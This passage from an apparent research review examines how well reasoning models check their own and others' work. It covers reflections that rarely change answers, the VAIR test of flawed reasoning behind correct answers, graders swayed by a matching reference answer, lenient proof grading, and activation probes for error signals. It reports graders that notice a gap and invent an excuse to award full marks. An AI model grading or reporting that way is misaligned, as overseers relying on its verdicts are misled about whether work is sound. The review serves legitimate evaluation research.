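Reasoning models often reach an answer, then check it or try another method. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find each possible answer in a trace, and counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection. It tested eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which suggests that they don't reflect mainly in response to difficulties.

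These percentages understate how useful reflection is. When an answer is already right, a good check should confirm it, so most checks by an accurate model will change nothing. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which means reflection had cut the error rate by more than half, from 5.6% to 2.6%. Over all five sets, it had cut the error rate by about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%. These are probably upper estimates, because an automatic detector chose where to stop and may sometimes have stopped too early.

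The same paper has one of the few comparisons of a model's reflections before and after reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the further gain from reflections by only 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to be right the first time and does little to improve their reflections.

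This is evidence that outcome rewards do not make models much better at correcting finished answers, but it is not evidence that they make models worse. Better first answers leave fewer errors to fix. If 40% of first answers had been wrong and reflections had repaired a net 3 percentage points, they would have repaired 7.5% of the errors. With 32.3% wrong and a net repair of 3.1 points, they would repair 9.6%, and the remaining errors are probably harder to fix. The measure also misses corrections made before the first answer. If a model notices a bad step halfway through, goes back and reaches the right result, its first answer is simply counted as correct. Outcome rewards could have improved this kind of self-monitoring without any sign of it in the reflections.

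Kang and colleagues also tested whether examples of successful correction teach models to correct themselves. They fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces for the same problems and varied the share of traces in which a right answer replaced a wrong one. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right 5.0% of the time for Llama and 4.1% for Qwen when none of the traces contained such a correction, compared with 5.3% and 3.6% when all of them did. The traces without corrections still contained a lot of rechecking. Together with Tsui's results, this suggests that models easily learn from traces to recheck their work, but that seeing errors corrected does not by itself teach them to find their own.

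### Checks that the answer ignores

A check can be correct and still have no influence on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the influence of each step by slightly changing the numbers in it and observing how the probability of the model's final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

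TTS = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|).

If changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 98% to 97% in the first case and from 40% to 10% in the second, the score is ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 (about a trillion parameters) and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of the decorative steps were checks.

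A step can score low even when the model is checking its work properly. If the derivation has already established the answer, a sound check may have no further effect. A step will also score low if the model recognises the altered number as a mistake and disregards it, which is what good self-monitoring would look like. The score measures a step's influence on the answer, so the share of decorative steps cannot be treated as the share of fake checks.

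In a more direct test from the same paper, Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers in the steps before a check but left the check itself correct. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong one. When they shifted the activations of ignored checks towards the pattern typical of influential steps, up to about 51% of these wrong answers became right. In these cases, the check contained what the model needed but the model had not used it, though a reader of the trace could reasonably assume that it had.

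A model can correctly explain an error and still repeat it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write trick questions for a psychological test. Only 59 of the first 256 questions (23%) met the rules. An automatic check identified the failures, and the model explained what had gone wrong before trying again. The average share of valid questions rose to 44%, but in 97 of 120 classified failures the model repeated the same kind of fault. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Writing test questions is very different from mathematics, and the graders were language models that agreed only moderately with people. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that habits models learn from problems with checkable answers carry over to tasks without such answers.

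### Long derivations and earlier errors

Uncaught errors matter more as derivations get longer. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the result, a derivation of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. At 99% accuracy, catching and fixing half of the errors as they occur would raise the 69 steps to about 138, so even unreliable self-monitoring is valuable if it rarely spoils correct steps.

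A model's errors on a long task are not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the model larger did not reduce this effect, but letting it reason before answering did. An unnoticed error can therefore make later mistakes more likely, even in steps that do not depend on the wrong result.

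The benefit of reasoning here is further evidence against the idea that reasoning models have simply become worse at monitoring their own work. The evidence is indirect, however, because a model could make fewer new mistakes without recognising its old ones. Following a supplied plan also leaves out much of what makes a proof difficult.

Long traces also give a checker more opportunities for false alarms. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. People checked the solutions section by section, marking whether each section changed strategy, helped towards the answer or contained an error. The solutions average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, with a maximum of 53 sections. If a checker had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound section,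 independently of the others, it would raise at least one false alarm in 56% of sound solutions with 16 sections and 93% of those with 53.

These lengths far exceed those in the experiments on stated confidence and inserted errors. Theron's traces could have at most 1,536 tokens, and Tsui's models had 1,024 tokens to continue. A warning that helps in a six-step solution could do more harm than good in a long one, since each false alarm gives the model another chance to abandon valid work.

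## Tests of whether models see flaws behind a correct answer

A model can check a solution without following its argument by solving the problem itself and approving the solution if the answers match. This shortcut works when flawed arguments lead to wrong answers, but it fails on the derivation about (x − 1)(x − 3). A model that gets 4 by its own method will find the same answer in the last line and may never examine the division in line 2. Chen and colleagues scored their models' verdicts by whether the final answer was correct, so their experiments could not distinguish this shortcut from real checking. A test that can distinguish them needs solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed argument.

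### The VAIR test

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a collection of 1,001 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. They made it from school word problems in GSM8K, competition problems in MATH, and ProcessBench. Each solution keeps its original answer but has one of four flaws.

| Flaw | How Sun and colleagues made it | Items |
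|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution uses a number the question no longer gives | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order, so that results appear before the steps they depend on | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash assert the answer in academic language instead of deriving it | 256 |

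Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models and 195 adults in the United States. The graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, with 3 for a flawless solution. Any mark below 3 on a flawed solution counted as detection. For comparison, they also solved the original problems and graded sound solutions and solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

| | Problems solved | Sound solutions given full marks | Wrong-answer solutions marked down | VAIR solutions marked down |
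|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 94.7% or more | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2% to 83.4% |
| 195 people | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest detection rate on VAIR, at 25.2%. GPT-5 detected 51.6% of the flaws, DeepSeek-R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. The models caught most circular arguments, but many overlooked shuffled steps and all did poorly at detecting missing steps. They also did worse on competition problems than on school problems.

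The wrong-answer solutions all came from Gemini 3 Flash, so graders might have recognised their style instead of their errors. Sun and colleagues therefore generated 240 more wrong-answer solutions in the style of the originals. Five of the models still marked down 89% to almost 100% of these. These models can evidently notice that something is wrong with a solution when its answer is wrong too.

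### A solution with a missing step

In one VAIR problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bicycle trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rode between the stops. The solution goes as follows.

1. The whole trip is 60 miles.
2. Henry first stopped after 20 miles.
3. He therefore had 60 − 20 = 40 miles left.
4. So he travelled 25 miles between the stops.

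The deleted step is 40 − 15 = 25. Without it, the solution never uses the 15 miles, and line 4 does not follow from line 3. DeepSeek-R1 read the lines in order and noticed that the 15 miles were missing, but it assumed the student had used the number "internally", called the omission minor and gave full marks.

Sun and colleagues distinguish forced rationalisation, in which a grader notices something odd and invents an excuse for it, from blind endorsement, in which the grader misses the flaw altogether. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 sort the graders' traces into these types and record whether the grader had solved the problem first or followed the solution step by step. Graders often solved the problem first. Both failures were common on VAIR but largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues call this pattern answer confirmation bias.

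These classifications are rough. Haiku agreed with human labels on about three quarters of 100 traces. Its instructions also defined solving first as a method in which the grader "glosses over" the student's steps, which builds part of the conclusion into the category. In the 100 traces labelled by hand, the graders followed the steps in 62 and solved the problem first in 38. Many failures may therefore resemble DeepSeek-R1's, in which the model read the argument and excused the gap.

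### Probes and answer patching

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause inside four open models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. They trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions that the model approved from flawed ones that it rejected, using activations from the end of each solution, just before the model began to grade it. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had approved. Sun and colleagues infer that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

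This probe alone cannot support that inference. In its training examples, the model's verdict was always correct, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead of whether the solution was valid. It would then misclassify the flawed solutions that the model approved. A second probe avoids this problem because it was trained on all three groups. In GPT-oss-20B, it still did little better than chance on the approved flawed solutions, which is better evidence that the information was missing.

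The results are less clear when separated by kind of flaw. The table compares how often each model's verdict and a probe trained on all three groups identified the flaw.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B, verdict | GPT-oss-20B, probe | Qwen3-235B, verdict | Qwen3-235B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
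| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B's activations contained much more information about shuffled steps than its verdicts reflected. If both figures cover the same solutions, the probe detected at least 61 of every 77 shuffled solutions that the model approved. In that case, the probe's accuracy must differ greatly between kinds of flaw, because it was near chance over all approved solutions. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the verdicts, so there is no sign that the activations contained information the verdicts didn't reflect.

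The high figures for shuffled steps may partly reflect the probe detecting an abrupt jump to the answer rather than faulty logic. The probe reads the activations at the answer line, and in a shuffled solution that line usually follows a step unrelated to the answer. Sun and colleagues also don't report the probe's false-alarm rate on sound solutions alongside these figures, which makes them hard to interpret.

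The last experiment tested whether the final answer affects the model's verdict. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had approved and raised the final answer by 1, for example from 9 to 10. They recorded the activations at the changed answer and inserted them as the model processed the original solution, a method called patching. The table shows how many approvals became rejections.

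| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations patched in all layers | Activations patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly influences the verdict, but this does not show that the models would find the flaw if the right answer were absent. A solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection for that reason alone. In one printed example, GPT-oss-20B approved a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching changed the leading term from 21a⁵ to 22a⁵, the model rejected the solution because of the wrong coefficient. The printed part of its reasoning contains no objection to the circular argument. Deleting the answer would be a better test, because the model could not then base its verdict on whether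 the given answer was right.

The first column also suggests that answer matching is not the full explanation. Qwen3-4B still approved about half of the solutions when the written answer was off by 1. If it had solved each problem correctly and compared the answers, it would have rejected all of these solutions.

### Whether training explains the VAIR results

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between solving and grading to training that rewards outcomes, but acknowledge that they did not vary the training. The differences between models offer little support for this explanation. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, caught more than three times as many flaws as o1, released in 2024. If outcome training steadily weakened this ability, newer models should not do so much better. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve grading, in which case the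 newer scores could not show what outcome rewards do by themselves.

Process reward models, which are trained to judge steps, had similar trouble. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. It also wrongly flagged about 21% of the sound solutions. Rewards for solving problems cannot be the direct cause, because this model was trained to score steps.

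Outcomes can still affect such a model's training through its labels. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model continue from it many times and recording how many continuations reach the right answer. If the problem asks for the largest solution of (x − 1)(x − 3) = x − 1, nearly every continuation after the invalid division by x − 1 will reach 4, so the division gets a good label. Sun and colleagues suspect that a strong solver also repairs gaps and disorder in the reasoning as it continues, which would give good labels to the steps around them. They have not tested this, but better solvers could plausibly produce worse checkers this way.

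Some of the models' apparent failures may be disagreements about how to mark. A teacher might reasonably fill in the missing step, 40 − 15 = 25, and give Henry's solution full marks. The instructions list "logical leaps" as a fault, but the one worked example out of six that omits a step is marked down only for inventing premises, according to its explanation. People were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step. The models' failure on shuffled steps is clearer, because one of the worked examples shows a shuffled solution that gets 1 out of 3. In another run, Sun and colleagues explicitly told the four open models to reject any solution with a gap, even if its answer was right, and all four were still much worse at grading solutions than at solving problems.

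The models compare better with people than their detection rates alone suggest. People graded only school problems, while the models' scores also cover harder competition problems. People were also stricter, marking down 17% of the sound solutions, while every model marked down less than 10%. Averaging the share of VAIR solutions marked down with the share of sound solutions given full marks accounts for this difference in strictness. On this measure, people score 79%, GPT-5 between 71% and 74%, and Claude Fable 5 at least 87%. GPT-5 therefore trails people by 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 23 points on detection alone.

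### Natural errors in physics solutions

The flaws in VAIR are artificial, and models may rarely write circular or shuffled solutions on their own. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used errors that models had made naturally. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a right answer and no error, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step. About 16% of the solutions with right answers therefore contained an error.

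Eight models then looked for the first false step in each solution, once without the reference answer and once with it. When the prompt included the answer, it described the answer as known to be correct but warned that a solution could reach it and still contain a false step. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions accepted. Random guessing scores 0.5.

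| Measure, averaged over the eight checkers | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Balanced accuracy, right-answer solutions only | 0.586 | 0.597 |
| First false step named exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |

Nearly all of the checkers' large apparent gain from knowing the answer comes from solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. Among the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, the share they flagged fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. A rule that only compared each solution's answer with the correct one would have missed all 24, but would still have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on the full set.

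The 8.3-point fall could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0. That range is consistent with a small benefit, but not with one near 29.9 points. The interval accounts only for the choice of questions, so other checkers might behave differently.

The 24 solutions also contain few serious failures. In eight, the model either abandoned the line of thought containing the error or later repaired the error. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a calculation error that did not affect the requested result. Only two reached the right answer without a valid argument. In one of the two, the model had to count a system's eigenvalues below 14, and it wrongly claimed that the non-zero ones come in equal pairs. The two values it took to be equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

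The labels for this group are less certain than the others. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models annotated all 237 in a structured debate. The physicists and the models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a faulty step, they chose the same one only about half the time. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label, and this author's judgement determined the label for 16 of the 24 critical solutions.

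### The swapped answer

The right-answer and wrong-answer solutions are different texts, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the answer. Yeadon and colleagues kept the solution fixed and changed only the answer given as correct in the prompt. They ran this test on seven of the eight checkers.

For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the checkers were told that the solution's wrong answer was correct. They flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. The apparent match made them overlook errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a checker without the answer had correctly identified the step with the error, but it passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the matching wrong answer, compared with 2 when given the true answer.

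The opposite swap created false alarms. When Yeadon and colleagues paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer to the same question, the share flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. These checkers were criticizing valid steps to explain why the reasoning and the answer didn't match, much as DeepSeek-R1 justified an invalid step.

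This experiment partly makes up for the weakness of the critical set. It does not rely on the 24 uncertain cases, and the effects are large and in the same direction for all seven checkers. Strong checkers were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the faulty solutions when it was not given the answer, but only 19.2% when it was given the matching wrong answer.

It is partly reasonable for a checker to respond this way. All 83 solutions with wrong answers contained an error, compared with 24 of the 154 with right answers, so matching a trustworthy reference answer is evidence that a solution is sound, but not that a particular false step is true. Trusted answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the collection and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

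The physics experiment also helps explain the VAIR results, because it suggests that a checker can be less likely to notice errors when a solution's final answer matches one it trusts. Models that can solve nearly all the VAIR problems can work out such an answer themselves, and it will match the one in the flawed solution. In the physics experiment, though, the prompt supplied the answer.

### Grading proofs

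Many competition problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to match. If answer matching were the only difficulty, models should grade these proofs well. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs by three models and had experts and six models mark them from 0 to 7. The table shows how far above or below the experts' marks four of these models marked on average.

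| Grader | Problem and proof only | With a reference solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.73 |

All of the models graded too generously without help. o3 did so mainly with bad proofs, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. *DeepSeekMath-V2* similarly observes that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs. These results show that a grader can be too lenient even when there is no answer to confirm.

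Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best grader, built on o3 and given the marking scheme, had repeatedly differed from the experts by at least 2 points. It gave too much credit about as often as too little. When it gave too much, it tended to reward proofs that followed the outline of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even if their central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors, such as reducing the problem to a case that doesn't cover it, as small gaps in justification. When it gave too little, it had often penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice, or required proof of trivial details.

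*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was similarly generous when grading its own solutions to 90 difficult olympiad problems and various models' solutions to problems from two 2025 competitions. It separated nearly complete proofs from the rest fairly well but gave too many points to weak and partial ones. Its marks were off by an average of 1.76 points on the first set and 2.32 on the second. Giving every proof the average mark would have produced smaller errors, of about 1.68 and 1.87 points. Still, its marks had a correlation of 0.60 with the experts' on the first set and 0.67 on the second, so they were useful for ranking proofs despite being badly calibrated, as can also happen with stated confidence.

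Mahdavi and colleagues suggest why skill at solving problems does not carry over to grading proofs. To judge how much an incomplete proof has achieved, a grader has to know whether its approach can be completed, and being able to solve the problem by another method is not enough to tell. The model's marks came closer to the experts' when it was given reference solutions and a marking scheme derived from those closest to the proof.

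More recent models still fall short of experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, wrote 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by inserting errors into correct proofs. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53.

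Most of the graders for which Ospanov and colleagues give detailed results were too generous, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was somewhat too harsh. Training on generated flawed proofs with marks raised the agreement of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without it. The model had apparently learned to apply a scheme more than to find errors unaided. Six problems with deliberately inserted errors are a narrow basis for general conclusions, and none of these grading studies compares the same model before and after outcome training.

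### Judging another's solution and monitoring one's own

In each of these tests, a model inspects a finished text for errors, so good results may overstate how well it would catch the same errors while writing. Tsui's results suggest that models also find their own errors harder to recognise than crude inserted ones. VAIR uses crude flaws, and it has no category for neglected preconditions, such as failing to rule out division by zero. Neglected preconditions were the most common flaw that Mang and colleagues found in their outcome-trained model's work.

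The evidence on whether models judge their own solutions worse is mixed. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues found that each of three graders was least accurate on proofs from its own model family. On average, Gemini scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high but o3's almost exactly right. However, DeepSeek-R1 also scored Gemini's proofs 0.96 points too high, so part of the excess may come from the proofs themselves. The o3 grader scored its own proofs too low. Yeadon and colleagues found no consistent difference for the two checkers that shared a family with a solver, but they could have detected only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

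A model in the middle of a derivation has no conclusion yet to compare with anything. To imitate this, Yeadon and colleagues showed the checkers one step at a time and hid the later ones. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the share of first errors identified exactly fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. Some of this decline may come from false alarms, since the checker judges each step separately.

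The results apply most directly to what a reasoning model does after reaching an answer. If it solves the problem again by another method and gets the same result, it could become more confident in its first argument even if that argument is invalid. This may be one reason the reflections Kang and colleagues examined so rarely changed an answer, although most of those answers were right and needed no change. Researchers could test this by persuading a model that its answer was right or wrong, without altering its trace, and measuring how often it found the false step.

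## Measurements of error signals inside the model

The models in Theron's experiment gave almost the same confidence after an error as after a sound step, but their activations might still have differed. Several studies have found that a model's activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its words do. It is harder to show that this difference reflects errors in the reasoning, and harder still to show how training affects it.

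### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect many traces from a model, label each one right or wrong, and record the activations at a chosen point, such as the last token. At any one layer of the network, the activations form a list of numbers h, often several thousand long. The simplest probe calculates

p(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. The language model itself does not change. Because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns, researchers test it on new problems, usually by its AUROC. As a further check, a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels should score about 0.5.

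A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the model uses it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) planted errors in the context of five models. A probe detected the errors almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98), but its score did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. To find out whether a model uses this information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

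### Errors or hard problems

A probe can also score well without detecting any errors. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of its attempts right on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. A probe that responds only to the difficulty of the problem would have an AUROC of 0.81. The best-known control is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The difficulty probe would give every attempt at a problem the same score, so its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

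A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct may be detecting the problem's difficulty rather than errors in the model's reasoning. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's program would pass its tests. It did so before the model had written any tokens, when there was no reasoning yet in which to detect errors. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most studies that predict correctness from activations do not control for difficulty.

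Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, claim that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in them. Their probe of Qwen2.5-3B's internal states distinguished wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on new mathematics problems. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, and averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on right ones. In a smaller test on 89 problems, the probe did almost as well after the first step (0.79) as after the whole trace (0.80). Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign of early awareness, but a first step often comes before any error, so the probe may have been picking up the problem's difficulty.

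To control for difficulty, they sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. Wrong traces scored higher by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three of the four ordinary models, but by only 0.13 in the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, far below the headline figure. In the one reasoning model they tested, wrong traces scored slightly lower than right ones, although only 14 problems had both kinds.

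Another of their experiments supports the difficulty explanation. They sampled 12 attempts at each problem and used the probe to choose the one least likely to be wrong.

| Way of choosing an answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By probe | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| At least one attempt right | 88% | 91% |

Yuan and colleagues count using the probe to choose between finished solutions among four failed attempts to use the signal. They conclude that the signal indicates errors but does not cause the model's behaviour. However, a signal only has to identify bad solutions to be useful for this choice; it does not have to affect the model's behaviour. The probe's poor choices suggest that it was much better at telling hard problems from easy ones than at telling bad solutions from good ones.

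Other hidden-state verifiers do better at this. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded how a model's activations changed between the start and end of its reasoning. They averaged these changes separately for 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect traces, then classified each new trace by the average it was closer to. On solutions to the 2024 AIME by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this rule was right 80.9% of the time. GPT-4o was right 58.6% of the time when it judged only the text after the reasoning, and 47.5% when it also saw the reasoning.

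A vote among all 64 attempts at each AIME problem gave the right answer 56.7% of the time. When Liang and colleagues restricted the vote to the 16 attempts their rule ranked highest, it was right 70.0% of the time, a gain of only four problems out of 30. The gain cannot come from recognising hard problems, because the rule compared attempts at the same problem. But right and wrong attempts can also differ in length or style, so the rule may not be detecting the error itself.

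### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

A reasoning model often reaches several answers before it settles on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these answers to test whether a model's activations show if an answer is correct while the model is still working. They split each reasoning trace into chunks at paragraphs containing phrases such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the correct one. For example, a trace that reached 12, went back, and then reached the correct answer, 15, twice would give one wrong chunk and two right ones. The probe read the activations at the last token of each chunk to predict whether the chunk's answer was correct.

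Zhang and colleagues tested six reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles. For DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on mathematics and 0.67 on logic. The highest AUROC, above 0.9, was for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. The probes were fairly well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.14. Many of them were linear, like the formula above.

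The probes did not always transfer to other kinds of problem. One trained on school word problems had an AUROC of 0.80 on competition mathematics but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. One trained on the logic puzzles had AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.81 on mathematics. Probes that detected a single, general error signal should have transferred more evenly. Zhang and colleagues did not compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, so problem difficulty may partly explain all these results.

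The researchers then used the probe to stop the 8-billion-parameter model early. With a threshold of 0.85, the model stopped at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and did not reduce accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about 5 percentage points less accurate for a similar number of tokens.

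Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models don't fully use the information they encode. But continuing to reason after reaching a right answer is a different fault from accepting a wrong one. An ordinary outcome reward doesn't penalize extra checks, so a model can learn to keep checking even if it has a clear internal signal that it is finished.

### Whether reasoning training strengthens the signal

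In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the same family as DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model. The probe did much worse on it, even when they judged both models by final answers alone. They suggest that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the signal. If so, reasoning training would have the opposite effect to the one this report asks about, but the comparison has several confounds:

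- DeepSeek's model learned only by imitating traces, so the result says nothing directly about outcome rewards.
- Both models came from the same base model, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Instruction tuning may have weakened the signal in one instead of reasoning training strengthening it in the other.
- Each probe read its own model's text. A long trace with several attempts contains more evidence about the answer, because the attempts may agree or disagree.
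- The reasoning model supplied about 6,300 labelled answers for training the probe, while the ordinary model supplied at most 1,000.

The difference in the text each model reads may matter most. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and backtracking from a reasoning model's traces, its stated confidence also became less informative, even though its weights had not changed. A fairer test would give both models the same traces to read.

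Imitation and reinforcement learning can also change a network by very different amounts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison of activations on a set of safety prompts. Models trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as the base, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the activations point in exactly the same direction. For models trained to imitate reasoning traces, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. According to the paper, this comparison does not support conclusions about reinforcement learning in general, because these particular models had barely changed.

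### A mechanism for checking one kind of answer

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, altered a model's activations to find the parts it uses to check its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the trained model lists attempts such as 40 − 14 + 20 = 46, marking each one "not 28", until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and writes "this works".

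Just before the model wrote its verdict, a probe could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones with over 90% accuracy at most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could change the verdict, making the model report a solution it had not found or reject one it had found.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the source of the signal among the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Of the 576 heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when the model reached it. Turning off all 33, or just three of them, almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, so it kept searching. Those three heads passed information to later parts of the network that made words such as "success" more likely.

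The base model had a similar mechanism before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues gave it five worked examples so it would use the same format, and turning off its target-reading heads again disrupted nearly all its checks. The three heads mattered less than in the trained model, so Lee and colleagues think reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. This supports the view that outcome rewards can improve self-monitoring when checking helps the model get the answer.

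Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is narrow. The target is in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two numbers. If it miscalculated an attempt and got the target, 28, it would presumably accept the attempt. Most derivations have no target to compare with, and an invalid step may not produce a visible mismatch. The model also reports this error signal in its next few words, so the experiment does not show a signal that goes unreported.

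### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

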